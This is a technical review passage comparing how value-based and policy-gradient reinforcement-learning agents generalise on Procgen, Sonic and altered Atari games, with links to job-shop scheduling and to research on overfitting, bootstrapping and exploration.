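An Atari game shows an agent nearly the same screens in every run, so a high score may come from memorised sequences of moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark to prevent this. In each of its 16 games, a program generates the layout, enemies and backgrounds of every level. To measure generalisation, researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels (500 at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one) and then test it on levels from the generator's full range. Scores are scaled so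 that 0 is what an agent can reach without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum.

This is an in-distribution test, but unlike the scheduling tests, it uses few training levels, which the agent plays repeatedly. A loss on new levels therefore comes from instance overfitting, not distribution overfitting.

PPO overfits heavily in the Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues trained it on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and in some games it needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. They also presented the training levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. The agents learned to pass the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still reports significant differences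 between PPO's training and test scores in every Procgen game.

Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, but they trained and tested both on the full range of levels. The comparison therefore measures how well each agent learns from varied levels, not how well it performs on held-out ones. PPO performed much more consistently, while Rainbow was clearly better in several games and did badly in others. With its usual settings, Rainbow had learned nothing useful. It improved once eight workers averaged their updates, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the variety of levels had made single updates too noisy. Corrêa and colleagues attributed their scheduling results to the higher variance of policy-gradient methods, but on Procgen the value-based agent, Rainbow, was the one that needed a change to reduce variance.

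The discount factors differed too. PPO used 0.999 and Rainbow 0.99, so distant rewards counted for much more in PPO's training.

In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) measured PPO's performance on the 200 easy training levels and on new ones. They also tested two changes. One randomly crops the images during training so that the agent relies less on exact positions. The other places the network's internal summary of the screen in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree-like data.

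| PPO version | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.561 | 0.348 |
| With random cropping | 0.445 | 0.354 |
| With a 32-number hyperbolic summary | 0.633 | 0.473 |

In Heist, where the player collects keys in a maze to reach a gem, standard PPO averaged 7.42 points on training levels and 2.92 on new ones. An agent that can't see the screen can reach 3.5, so the behavior PPO learned in training lowered its score in unfamiliar mazes.

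Random cropping lowered PPO's training score by a fifth but left its score on new levels, the one that matters, about the same. Ranking the two versions by training score would therefore have wrongly put the cropped one far behind. The hyperbolic version of PPO raised the score on new levels by 36% and the training score by only 13%. The same change also improved Rainbow in 13 of the 16 games, so at least part of the weakness on Procgen comes from the network's representation of the screen, which both algorithms rely on.

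A value-based agent has since overtaken standard PPO on new levels. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several networks that predict the distribution of returns, restricted the bootstrapped targets, and reset parts of the network when a few weights grew too large. After training on 200 easy levels, the agent averaged 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. Its advantage was largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, and smaller in Heist and Maze, where rewards are rare.

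By the interquartile mean, Chen and colleagues' agent leads PPO 0.39 to 0.27, but the size of the lead is uncertain because they took PPO's scores from the original Procgen publication instead of training it again. The PPO scores of Cetin and colleagues, averaged in the same way over the 16 games, give 0.35, which would cut the lead by two thirds. The hyperbolic PPO from 2022 scores higher than the new agent, at 0.473 to 0.40. A good value-based agent can now compete with standard PPO on unseen levels, but these results don't show that either type of agent is better in general. Chen and colleagues' summary also covers only new levels, so it doesn't show whether their agent overfits less or learns the games better.

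### Levels made by human designers

People design the levels of commercial games, reusing objects and ideas but not following a fixed random procedure. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and set 11 aside for testing. Each test level comes from a zone with several levels, so the agent mostly meets familiar objects in new layouts. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

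Agents may keep learning during the test. They play each test level for a million steps, and the main score is the average across all their attempts. A high score can therefore come from skills learned on other levels, fast learning on the new one, or both.

Nichol and colleagues first trained Rainbow and PPO from scratch on each test level. They then trained one agent with each algorithm on all 47 training levels and continued training it on each test level.

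| Agent | Test levels, average of all attempts | Test levels, final attempts | Training levels, final attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 | |
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 | |
| Rainbow, trained on other levels first | 2,969 | 3,704 | 3,152 |
| PPO, trained on other levels first | 3,128 | 3,926 | 5,084 |

Rainbow scored far higher than PPO when both trained from scratch, winning on 10 of the 11 levels, but PPO scored slightly higher when both had first trained on other levels. PPO's lead is weak evidence that it is better in that second setting, because the margins of error overlap, Rainbow still won on five levels, and Rainbow would have had the higher average without Green Hill Zone.

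The PPO agent that had trained on many levels was well ahead of its Rainbow counterpart on those levels, and it stayed ahead on the new ones by a much smaller margin. The amount of earlier experience changed the order, so the flip is not a rank reversal of the kind found in scheduling.

PPO was at a disadvantage when it started from scratch because it collected 8,192 steps before each round of updates. A million steps therefore allowed only about 122 rounds, while Rainbow could keep reusing old experience from its replay buffer. A simple script that ignored the screen and repeated its best sequences of moves scored 1,904, well above PPO.

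Earlier training more than doubled PPO's final score but left Rainbow's unchanged. Rainbow had not learned the training levels nearly as well as PPO, so it is unclear from this experiment whether it transferred little of what it had learned or had learned too little to benefit.

The PPO agent also showed signs of overfitting. After about 50 million steps on the training levels, further training kept raising its score there but not on the test levels. Its score before any practice on a test level had largely stopped rising after the first few million steps. Human players, after two hours on the training levels, averaged 7,438 over an hour on each test level, more than twice the score of any agent.

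### Atari games in other modes

Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes that change the speed of objects, hide some of them or raise the difficulty. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of each of four games, then tested it in other modes without further learning. They averaged the results over five training runs.

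They also trained a version with two standard remedies for overfitting. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step (here 5% in the image layers and 10% in the next layer), so the network can't depend on a few of them. The second remedy adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DQN}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

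with λ = 0.0001. Both are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

| Game and new mode | DQN from default mode | Same, with regularisation | DQN trained in the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
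| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

The clearest case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode, close to its best. Letting some cars change speed halved its score, although everything on the screen looked the same.

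Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the two modes with heavier traffic, the agent's score rose and then fell while the agent was still refining its play in the default mode. This is the direct evidence of distribution overfitting that the scheduling experiments lack. The pattern was much less visible in the more complicated games.

Regularisation mostly removed the decline in Freeway, and scores in the other modes rose through most of training. In heavy traffic, however, the regularised agent scored only slightly more than an agent that repeats the single best action, which scores 5.0 in the first heavy-traffic mode and 4.2 in the second. Regularisation stopped DQN from doing worse than this fixed rule, but the agent could hardly dodge the new traffic. With cars that change speed, the regularised agent scored 20.6, compared with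 7.5 for repeating one action, so some of what it had learned carried over to that mode.

Farebrother and colleagues also used Freeway to choose the strength of both remedies, so it is a favourable test of them. Results in the other games were mixed. The largest gain, in Space Invaders with moving shields, had a standard deviation of 221 points, and performance in Breakout got worse.

Regularisation helped more when the agent could continue learning in the new mode. In Hero starting at level 5, the regularised agent scored 4,105 points after another 50 million frames of training, while the ordinary agent scored 497. An agent trained from scratch in that mode for 50 million frames scored 1,425. Earlier training had therefore helped the regularised agent learn the new mode but hindered the ordinary one. The scores of 4,105 and 1,425 both varied widely between runs.

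These experiments didn't include a policy-gradient agent, so they can't show whether DQN overfits more than PPO. Regularisation seems to help both. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which dropout and a weight penalty improved PPO on held-out levels and slightly lowered its training scores.

### Games that became easier

People might also do worse in a harder mode, so an agent's low score there doesn't prove that it learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore changed Atari games in ways that should make them no harder, and often easier. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while the game runs. It can stop the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys in Kangaroo or recolour a boxer.

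They tested six agents trained on the original games. Four are value-based:

- **DQN**, the basic version.
- **C51**, the distributional version.
- **MDQN**, which adds an entropy term to the reward to steady training.
- **i-DQN**, which learns a chain of value functions, each serving as the target for the next.

The two policy-gradient agents are PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience on many machines at once. There was no Rainbow agent.

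The table summarises the raw scores on 32 altered versions of 17 games. C51 was available for only 12 of those games, with 21 altered versions.

| Agent | Family | Versions where it lost at least half its score | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value-based | 22 of 32 | −87% |
| i-DQN | Value-based | 21 of 32 | −82% |
| MDQN | Value-based | 21 of 32 | −76% |
| C51 | Value-based | 10 of 21 | −44% |
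| PPO | Policy-gradient | 18 of 32 | −75% |
| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | 15 of 32 | −33% |

(Raw scores are a rough measure, because random play also earns different amounts in different versions. Blüml and colleagues subtract the random agent's score, and they too found large drops for every agent.)

C51's median drop was smaller mostly because it was tested on an easier set of games. On those same 21 versions, PPO also lost at least half its score 10 times, and DQN 12 times. Predicting the whole distribution of returns therefore made little difference to how often the agent failed.

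Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version of it. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. These results make it unlikely that the agents' losses are generally due to having fewer chances to score, although removing enemies can remove such chances and might explain some of the losses.

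With every car in Freeway stopped, the chicken only has to walk across, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0, MDQN almost 0 and PPO about 8. IMPALA scored 35, slightly more than in the original game. In Pong, Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moved towards the agent. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and PPO from winning by 18 to losing by 15. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, which doesn't work when the paddle is frozen.

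### Whether the order of the two families changes

Despite these drops, DQN and PPO kept their original order in 20 of the 32 altered versions, swapped in nine and tied in three. DQN moved ahead in six of the nine swaps, but in several swaps both agents had nearly failed. In one altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, for example, DQN scored 333 points and PPO 326, down from 4,232 and 7,225 in the original version.

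The clearest reversal in PPO's favour is in Space Invaders. Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which players might not notice.

| Agent | Original game | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| MDQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

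All three value-based agents scored at least twice as high as PPO in the original game, but lower than PPO when the shields moved by three pixels. Only plain DQN was clearly worse, because the other two agents' confidence intervals overlap with PPO's. PPO's gain here resembles its rise from last place on new 6×6 scheduling instances to first on Taillard's benchmark. However, this is only one of 17 games, and ranking swaps in the others sometimes favored PPO and sometimes the value-based agents.

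The comparison doesn't isolate the learning method, so IMPALA's better results may not mean that policy-gradient agents cope better with altered games. IMPALA also used a larger image network than most of the other agents. Blüml and colleagues describe PPO's network inconsistently, once as the small one that DQN used and once as the larger IMPALA type. Most of the agents also came from different public collections, with different training code.

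Blüml and colleagues conclude that the network and the form of its input matter more than the algorithm. In Boxing, for example, a PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player's boxer turned red. Another PPO agent, which received masks showing where the objects were but not their colours, scored 96 in both versions. However, agents with such inputs still did badly in most games where the rules changed.

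As of late 2026, newer value-based agents are competitive with PPO on unseen Procgen levels, but all the tested agents from both families are fragile on altered Atari games. Neither result supports a general rule that value-based agents transfer worse.

### Limits of the comparison with scheduling

Scheduling agents are less exposed to some of these failures. Their graph network receives processing times and the order of operations as numbers, so it cannot learn to rely on irrelevant backgrounds or colours. Corrêa and colleagues also trained their agents on thousands of different instances, whereas the Procgen agents repeated 200 or 500 levels. Procgen's large gaps between training and test scores are a poor guide to how much a scheduler overfits, but they do show that a policy can score well in training and still have little general skill.

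The altered Atari games are a closer match for benchmarks such as Demirkol's, which change processing times and routing. In both, an agent can rely on a pattern that holds throughout training but disappears in testing. For instance, a scheduler might learn to rely on queues building up evenly across machines, as a Pong agent learns to track its opponent.

Games provide much less evidence about the effect of size, the change that seemed to affect the scheduling rankings most. Procgen agents always choose among 15 actions and see screens with the same number of pixels, whereas a scheduler moved from 6×6 to a Taillard instance faces more possible moves and far larger total penalties. Procgen's Maze varies in size from 3×3 to 25×25, but the standard training levels already cover that range. Training DQN and PPO only on small mazes and testing them on large ones would show whether DQN also has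 trouble with larger mazes, as it did with longer tours, when the network and the number of actions stay fixed.

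## Experiments that trace overfitting to learning values

Comparing trained agents shows which one transfers better, but rarely why. Several research groups have looked for a cause in how agents learn values. They started from the idea that predicting a value can require details of an instance that aren't needed to choose an action. A network that learns those details may do worse on instances where they no longer apply.

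### The same action with different values

Suppose two levels of a game open with the same scene on different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to go right. The player reaches a reward of 10 after 10 steps in one level and after 100 steps in the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.04 in the short level and 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66 in the long one.

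If a value network ignores the background, its best prediction is the average value, 6.35, which is off by 2.69 in both levels. It can remove that error by learning which background belongs to the short level, but this will mislead it when a new level has the same background. The background doesn't help a policy, because the right action is the same in both levels.

The differences between actions also vary much less than the values do. Wasting a step lowers the value by 1%, which is 0.09 in the short level and 0.04 in the long one. A network that predicts only this difference, the advantage, therefore gains little by identifying the level.

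DQN, even in its dueling version, uses one network to estimate values and choose actions, so it can't separate the two tasks. PPO can separate them, but only if its critic shares no layers with the policy.

### Separate networks for the policy and the critic

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case of overfitting from value learning in the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with equivalent scenes on different backgrounds. A PPO agent finished one in 24 steps and the other in 50. From the first screen, it predicted a higher value for the shorter level, although the scene doesn't indicate the level's length. Within a level, the agent's predictions rose almost in a straight line as it approached the goal. An agent trained on 10,000 levels instead of 200 did not show this pattern and did better on new levels.

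Giving the policy and the critic separate networks seems an obvious remedy, but earlier researchers had found that it badly damaged training. The policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, so the policy network had relied on the critic's signal to learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus replaced that signal with advantage prediction. In their agent, DAAC, one network learns the policy and predicts advantages, and a second network learns values. The policy network maximises

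$$J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a L_A,$$

where J is PPO's usual objective, S a bonus for keeping actions random, L the squared error of the advantage predictions, and the two α's are weights. The value network helps to compute the advantages but never changes the policy network's weights directly.

A second version, IDAAC, also discourages the policy network from tracking progress through a level. An extra network learns to predict which of two screens came first, and the policy network learns features that make this prediction hard.

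Raileanu and Fergus trained each agent ten times on 200 levels of each Procgen game. This table sets PPO's score to 100 in each column:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) also has separate networks, but it periodically trains the policy network to predict values too. It beat IDAAC by 12 points on the training levels and lost to it by 11 on new levels. The scores had standard deviations of about 6 points across the ten runs, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. DAAC and IDAAC scored too similarly to tell apart, which suggests that IDAAC's extra network contributed little on average.

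Two other agents, tested on four games, each lacked part of DAAC's design. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other kept PPO's shared network and added advantage prediction. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels, so neither a separate value network nor advantage prediction was enough alone. But both also did worse on the training levels, so part of DAAC's lead on new levels may come from learning the games better rather than from overfitting less.

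Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels and predicted values less accurately. This fits their explanation, but more levels would make values harder to predict even if learning accurate values did not harm generalization.

These experiments all use policy-gradient agents. They show that learning values can harm a policy that shares a network with the value function, but not that DQN overfits more than PPO. Raileanu and Fergus expect the largest gains where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and levels vary in length. A job-shop agent receives data on every remaining operation, and all instances of the same size take the same number of decisions, so it has much less to gain from memorising how long an instance will last.

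### How far one update spreads

The way an agent learns values may matter as well as what the values contain. When a network corrects its prediction for one state, the shared weights also change its predictions for other states. Researchers call this effect interference, although it can be helpful. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured it between states x and y as

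$$\bar\rho(x,y) = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(y),$$

where f is the network's output and ∇f the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. If the result is positive, raising the prediction for x also raises it for y. If it is zero, the network behaves like a table with a separate entry for each state. As *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out, such a network can't extrapolate at all, although strong interference doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates correctly.

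Bengio and colleagues first compared image classifiers with agents that identified the same images. The classifiers saw the whole image, while the agents started with an 8×8 window in the centre. At each step, an agent could either move the window to uncover more of the image or name one of ten classes. An episode ended when the agent answered correctly or after 20 steps. The agents learned with double DQN or REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that needs no value estimates.

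The researchers varied the number of training images and the size of the networks. With enough training images, double DQN networks with less interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps. Classifiers with less interference tended to have smaller gaps, while REINFORCE mostly showed no strong relationship between interference and the gap.

These are only correlations, and the number of training images explained most of the variation in the gaps. Networks that learned to predict numbers in two ordinary data sets also behaved somewhat like double DQN, although they did not bootstrap. Part of the pattern may therefore come from predicting numbers instead of choosing classes.

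A second experiment kept the data the same and changed only the learning targets. Bengio and colleagues recorded a trained Rainbow agent playing three Atari games. They used the recordings to train some networks to copy the agent's values and others to match bootstrapped targets, which are based on a network's own predictions. After updating a network on one state, they measured how its error changed at states up to 30 steps earlier or later.

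When networks copied the finished Rainbow agent's values, the error also fell at nearby states, especially within ten steps. With bootstrapped targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers the updates slightly increased the error. Another group of networks used one-step targets but took the next state's value from that agent, and their updates improved nearby states about as much as direct copying did. The problem therefore came from networks learning from their own unfinished predictions, not from one-step targets alone.

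Errors that change sign from one state to the next could explain why learning values leads to overfitting. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, so each state's target is the prediction for the next state. If successive predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the first five should all rise, and raising one also moves its neighbours in the right direction. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large, but raising one prediction also raises a neighbour that should fall. A network that treats states separately avoids this problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN networks with strong interference between states and frequent sign changes scored much worse than the others.

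The clearest evidence about bootstrapping comes from a method that mixes targets of different lengths. Its setting ranges from 0, which gives the one-step target, to 1, which gives the observed return with no bootstrapping. As Bengio and colleagues raised the setting, updates at neighbouring states became more alike. They did not measure whether agents trained this way also did better on altered games.

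Slightly reducing bootstrapping did not consistently help in the scheduling experiments. The multi-step agent ranked eighth or ninth on Taillard at all three training sizes, but on the flexible benchmarks it ranked last when trained on 6×6 and first when trained on 20×10. This is a weak test because the agent's targets contained only two or four real rewards, few for schedules of 36 to 200 decisions.

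### Why early targets encourage memorising

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue that bootstrapped training corrects some errors much sooner than others. Suppose every prediction is too low by 5 and the discount factor is 0.99. Each target includes the discounted prediction for the next state, so it is too low by 4.95. The training error is then only 0.05, and the predictions change slowly. If successive predictions instead alternate between 5 too high and 5 too low, the training error is 9.95, nearly twice the actual error.

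For a table of values and a fixed policy, Lyle and colleagues split the initial error into parts. After training time t, each part has shrunk by the factor

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\mu)},$$

where μ measures how smoothly that part varies along the agent's path. It is 1 for an error that stays constant and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. At t = 1, with γ = 0.99, 99% of the constant error remains but only 14% of the flipping one. Training on observed returns would leave 37% of both.

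Early in training, the value targets contain sharp local differences but little of the broad pattern that would help with new states. A network that fits them may learn to treat nearby states separately and continue to do so later. To illustrate this, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function. The networks fitted the training states but made poor predictions for states between them.

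They tested the same idea on full agents by measuring update rank. They updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions changed at all the sampled states. The rank is 1 if every update changes the predictions in the same proportions across states, and it equals the number of states if each update changes only the prediction for its own state.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose well above that of an untrained network after about 5 million frames. Networks trained without rewards kept a low rank, as expected from the theory, because their targets had no sharp differences to fit. C51, which predicts the whole distribution of returns, gave similar results to DQN.

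Lyle and colleagues also compared PPO and DAAC on ten training levels of each Procgen game. Early in training, DAAC's separate critic had the highest update rank in every game, and removing the critic's influence gave the policy a much lower rank in games such as BigFish, Heist and Miner. Later, the ranks of some policies rose above the critic's.

The critic's high update rank may not come from bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues treat the critic as trained only by bootstrapping, but Raileanu and Fergus define its target as the total discounted reward observed after each state. If the critic did learn from observed returns, its high rank would suggest that values are hard to predict in general. Update rank is also measured on states from the training levels, so it is at most indirect evidence about new levels.

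### Copying a finished agent into a new network

If the early targets cause lasting damage, a new network that is never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this through distillation, training a randomly initialised network to copy a finished agent.

Researchers trained networks to copy either DQN's values or its chosen actions on four Atari games. Both kinds of network changed their actions less than DQN did when the researchers added random noise to the screen or blended two screens. The networks that copied actions were the most robust to noise and matched or nearly matched DQN's score in three of the four games.

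New networks trained to copy PPO's action probabilities on Procgen did clearly better than the original agents on new levels in five games: BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. The benefit varied a lot between games, so early memorising can't be equally important in all of them.

Besides avoiding bootstrapping, the copies had the advantage of learning from fixed targets and a fixed dataset, while the original PPO agent's policy and data kept changing. Copying an agent whose critic had learned only from observed returns would help to separate these explanations. If copying that agent brought the same gain, the cause would be the changing policy and data, or the fresh start.

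The same method could test the schedulers. New networks could learn to copy the value-based agents trained on 6×6 instances, using only 6×6 schedules, and then run on the Taillard benchmark. If their results were closer to PPO's than the original agents' were, the original networks' training history would explain part of the rank reversal. The Procgen results don't settle this, because they concern overfitting to training instances.

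### Critics that reason before predicting

Work on language models shows that a critic's design can affect how well it handles unfamiliar problems, even without bootstrapping. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained critics to read an unfinished maths solution and predict the chance that the language model writing it would reach the right answer. A standard critic outputs a number in one pass, while their new critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

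Both critics learned from the final results of the same language model, whose weights stayed fixed. Shan and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the model's actual success rate over several continuations of each partial solution. They also judged how much each set of test problems differed from the training problems.

| Test problems | Reasoning critic's error | One-pass critic's error | Lower by | Shift from training |
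|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% | None |
| Math500 | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% | Mild |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% | Moderate |
| GPQA | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% | High |

(Errors are mean squared errors.)

The reasoning critic's advantage was much larger on shifted problems, although it was slightly smaller at the highest shift than at the moderate one. The one-pass critic's error did not rise steadily with the shift. It was lower on AIME24 than on problems like those in training, perhaps because the language model fails most of the hard AIME24 problems, which makes its success rate easier to predict.

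The reasoning critic also used more computation per prediction and had a prompt describing the language model's size and recent success rate. Removing that information raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058, so the information explains only part of its lead. When Shan and colleagues increased the size of one-pass critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the critics did not become reliably more accurate. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions require more successive steps of computation than a single pass allows.

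This is a problem of expressing values, like the one Ståhlberg and colleagues raised for planning, and is separate from the early memorising that Lyle and colleagues describe. The experiment measured how accurate the critics were on shifted problems, but did not test whether better critics produced policies that transferred better.

### Returns outside the distributional agent's range

Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, value predictions close to the optimal values lead to near-optimal solutions. Less accurate predictions can still work if they rank the actions correctly.

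Distributional DQN could stop ranking actions correctly on large instances because it can only predict returns within a fixed range. If the range is −200 to 0 and two actions have true returns of −230 and −260, the closest prediction the agent can make for either is −200, so the actions tie. Plain DQN has no such limit. Corrêa and colleagues chose a separate range for each training size, so the 6×6 agent's range may have been too narrow for the benchmarks, but nobody has tested this explanation.

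The size of the returns depends on the reward, and Corrêa and colleagues give neither a reward formula nor the ranges they chose. If the reward is the one that Zhang and colleagues used, the total penalty over a schedule is the makespan minus the length of the longest job. A rough estimate of the return at the first decision spreads this penalty evenly over all N decisions:

$$G_0 \approx -\frac{\text{makespan}-\text{longest job}}{N}\cdot\frac{1-0.99^N}{1-0.99}.$$

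The table applies this formula to distributional DQN. The length of the longest job is estimated from the rules for drawing processing times. The last two rows use averages over all instances and the makespans of the agent trained on 10×5.

| Instances | Decisions | Longest job | Makespan | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 6×6 | 36 | 390 | 552 | −140 |
| New 10×5 | 50 | 350 | 676 | −260 |
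| New 20×10 | 200 | 670 | 1,390 | −310 |
| Taillard | 716 | 1,120 | 2,770 | −230 |
| Demirkol | 613 | 2,260 | 5,861 | −590 |

Taillard's instances are larger than any in training, but discounting keeps their returns small. Their estimated return is well beyond the typical 6×6 return but within the range that would have occurred in training on 10×5 or 20×10. This fits the results of distributional DQN, which collapsed on Taillard when trained on 6×6 but did well when trained on either of the other two sizes. The 10×5 agent's good result may therefore be consistent with the conjecture, even though Taillard's instances are larger than those it trained on.

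The results on Demirkol are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The estimated return on Demirkol is more than twice that on 10×5 instances, yet the agent trained on 10×5 came third of nine. Rainbow, like distributional DQN, predicts a distribution over a fixed range, but when both were trained on 6×6 instances, Rainbow came third on Lawrence and distributional DQN came last.

The evidence from the flexible problem is also mixed. By a similar estimate, going from 20×10 to 40×10 roughly doubles the returns on the flexible problem but raises them by only about a third on the job-shop problem. Distributional DQN kept its rank on the larger job-shop instances and lost it on the larger flexible ones, which is consistent with the conjecture. The results on the Dauzère instances fit the conjecture less well. Makespans there are more than ten times those of the 20×10 training instances, so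 returns should be much larger still, but the agent trained on 20×10 came sixth with a gap of 11.7%.

A first check, which needs no new training, is to run the saved 6×6 agent on Taillard and measure how much probability it assigns to the lowest returns in its range. If it assigns them very little, the lower limit of that range is probably not harming its choices.

A stronger experiment would train distributional DQN on 6×6 with its original range and with a wider one, several times each. A wider range alone might not help, because small training instances would never produce the largest penalties. The experiment should also include quantile regression DQN, which learns the return at each of several fixed probabilities and so needs no preset range. Corrêa and colleagues plan to test this method. Van Remmerden and colleagues already use a quantile-based critic for scheduling, but their agent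 learns from stored data instead of its own trials, so comparing it with distributional DQN would not isolate the effect of the range.

If the fixed-range agents repeatedly did badly on Taillard and the quantile agents did not, the conjecture would have strong support. If both did badly, the cause would more likely be difficulty predicting returns at unfamiliar sizes. If the original version usually did well, the 6×6 agent probably came last because of one bad training run.

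## Experiments that trace failure to what the agent saw in training

An agent can learn only from the situations it meets in training. If these cover too few kinds of state, the agent may face decisions in a test that it has never practised, whether it acts on predicted values or on a policy. On this account, the variety of its experience matters more than which of these two methods it uses, and more varied training data should improve transfer even if the learning method stays the same.

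The variety of an agent's training data depends on its own choices as well as the number of training instances. Those choices determine which states it visits, so two agents can train on the same instances and see very different states. An agent that quickly settles on good moves seldom sees the states that follow bad ones.

### Exploring beyond the best route

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that poor exploration is a key reason why value-based agents had trailed policy-gradient agents on Procgen. They began with a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner four moves away. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. Reaching the goal earns 2 points, and every other move subtracts 0.04. The agents stored their value estimates in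 a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so the weaknesses of neural networks could not affect the result.

One agent explored by taking a random action with probability ε. The other took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state, t the total number of steps so far, and c the strength of the bonus. The bonus draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried.

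Both agents soon found the best route from the training start. From the new start, the agent that explored at random did worse and its results varied widely over 100 runs, while the one with the bonus reliably found the best route. Jiang and colleagues gave each agent the exploration setting that led to its best test results, so poor tuning doesn't explain the difference.

Counting visits is little use in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues instead built a value-based agent, EDE, with several output layers, called heads. Each head predicts N quantiles of the return, as quantile regression DQN does. The agent measures its uncertainty about an action by how much its M heads disagree:

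$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2,$$

where θ with subscripts i and j is head i's prediction for quantile j, and the barred θ is the average of that quantile over the heads.

Suppose there are two heads and two quantiles. If both heads predict 2 and 8, the return is unpredictable but the heads' predictions match, so σ² is 0 and exploring further would teach the agent little. This can happen when short and long levels start with the same scene. If one head predicts 4 and 4 and the other predicts 6 and 6, σ² is 1, and more experience could bring the predictions closer together. EDE takes the action with the highest predicted value plus a multiple of σ. Several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel with different multiples, so some keep exploring after others have mostly stopped.

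EDE's median score on new Procgen levels was almost three times that of the same kind of quantile agent without the new exploration. This exploration was enough for EDE to beat PPO on average, three years before the value-based agent of Chen and colleagues did. EDE also had a higher median than IDAAC, the policy-gradient agent of Raileanu and Fergus, but about the same mean, which implies that it still scored lower than IDAAC in some games.

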